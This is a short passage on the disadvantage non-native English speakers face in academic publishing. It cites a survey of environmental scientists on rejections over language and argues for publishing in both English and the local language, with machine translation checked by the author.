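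The burden of publishing in English falls mostly on people who grew up speaking another language. Leslie (2025), in *AI’s Talent for Translation Lowers Language Barriers*, recounts that Amano began learning English in the seventh grade in Japan. In 2023, Amano and colleagues published a survey of 908 environmental scientists from eight countries. Non-native speakers reported having papers rejected because of their English about 2.5 times as often as native speakers did, and being asked by reviewers to improve it 12.5 times as often. The answers rely on memory, and the respondents were not AI researchers, but the burden of writing in a second language is similar in any field.

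Local readers can also lose out if universities and archives reward only the English version, because authors then have less reason to write in their own language. The Japanese papers on safety confirmation were useful to factory engineers partly because they were in Japanese, and Wang and colleagues' survey gives Chinese students an introduction they can read quickly. Publishing both versions would keep these readers, and machine translation has made this much easier. Someone who understands the method, usually the author, still has to compare the two versions. The author may read English well enough to catch a wrong term even if writing the whole paper in English would have taken weeks.
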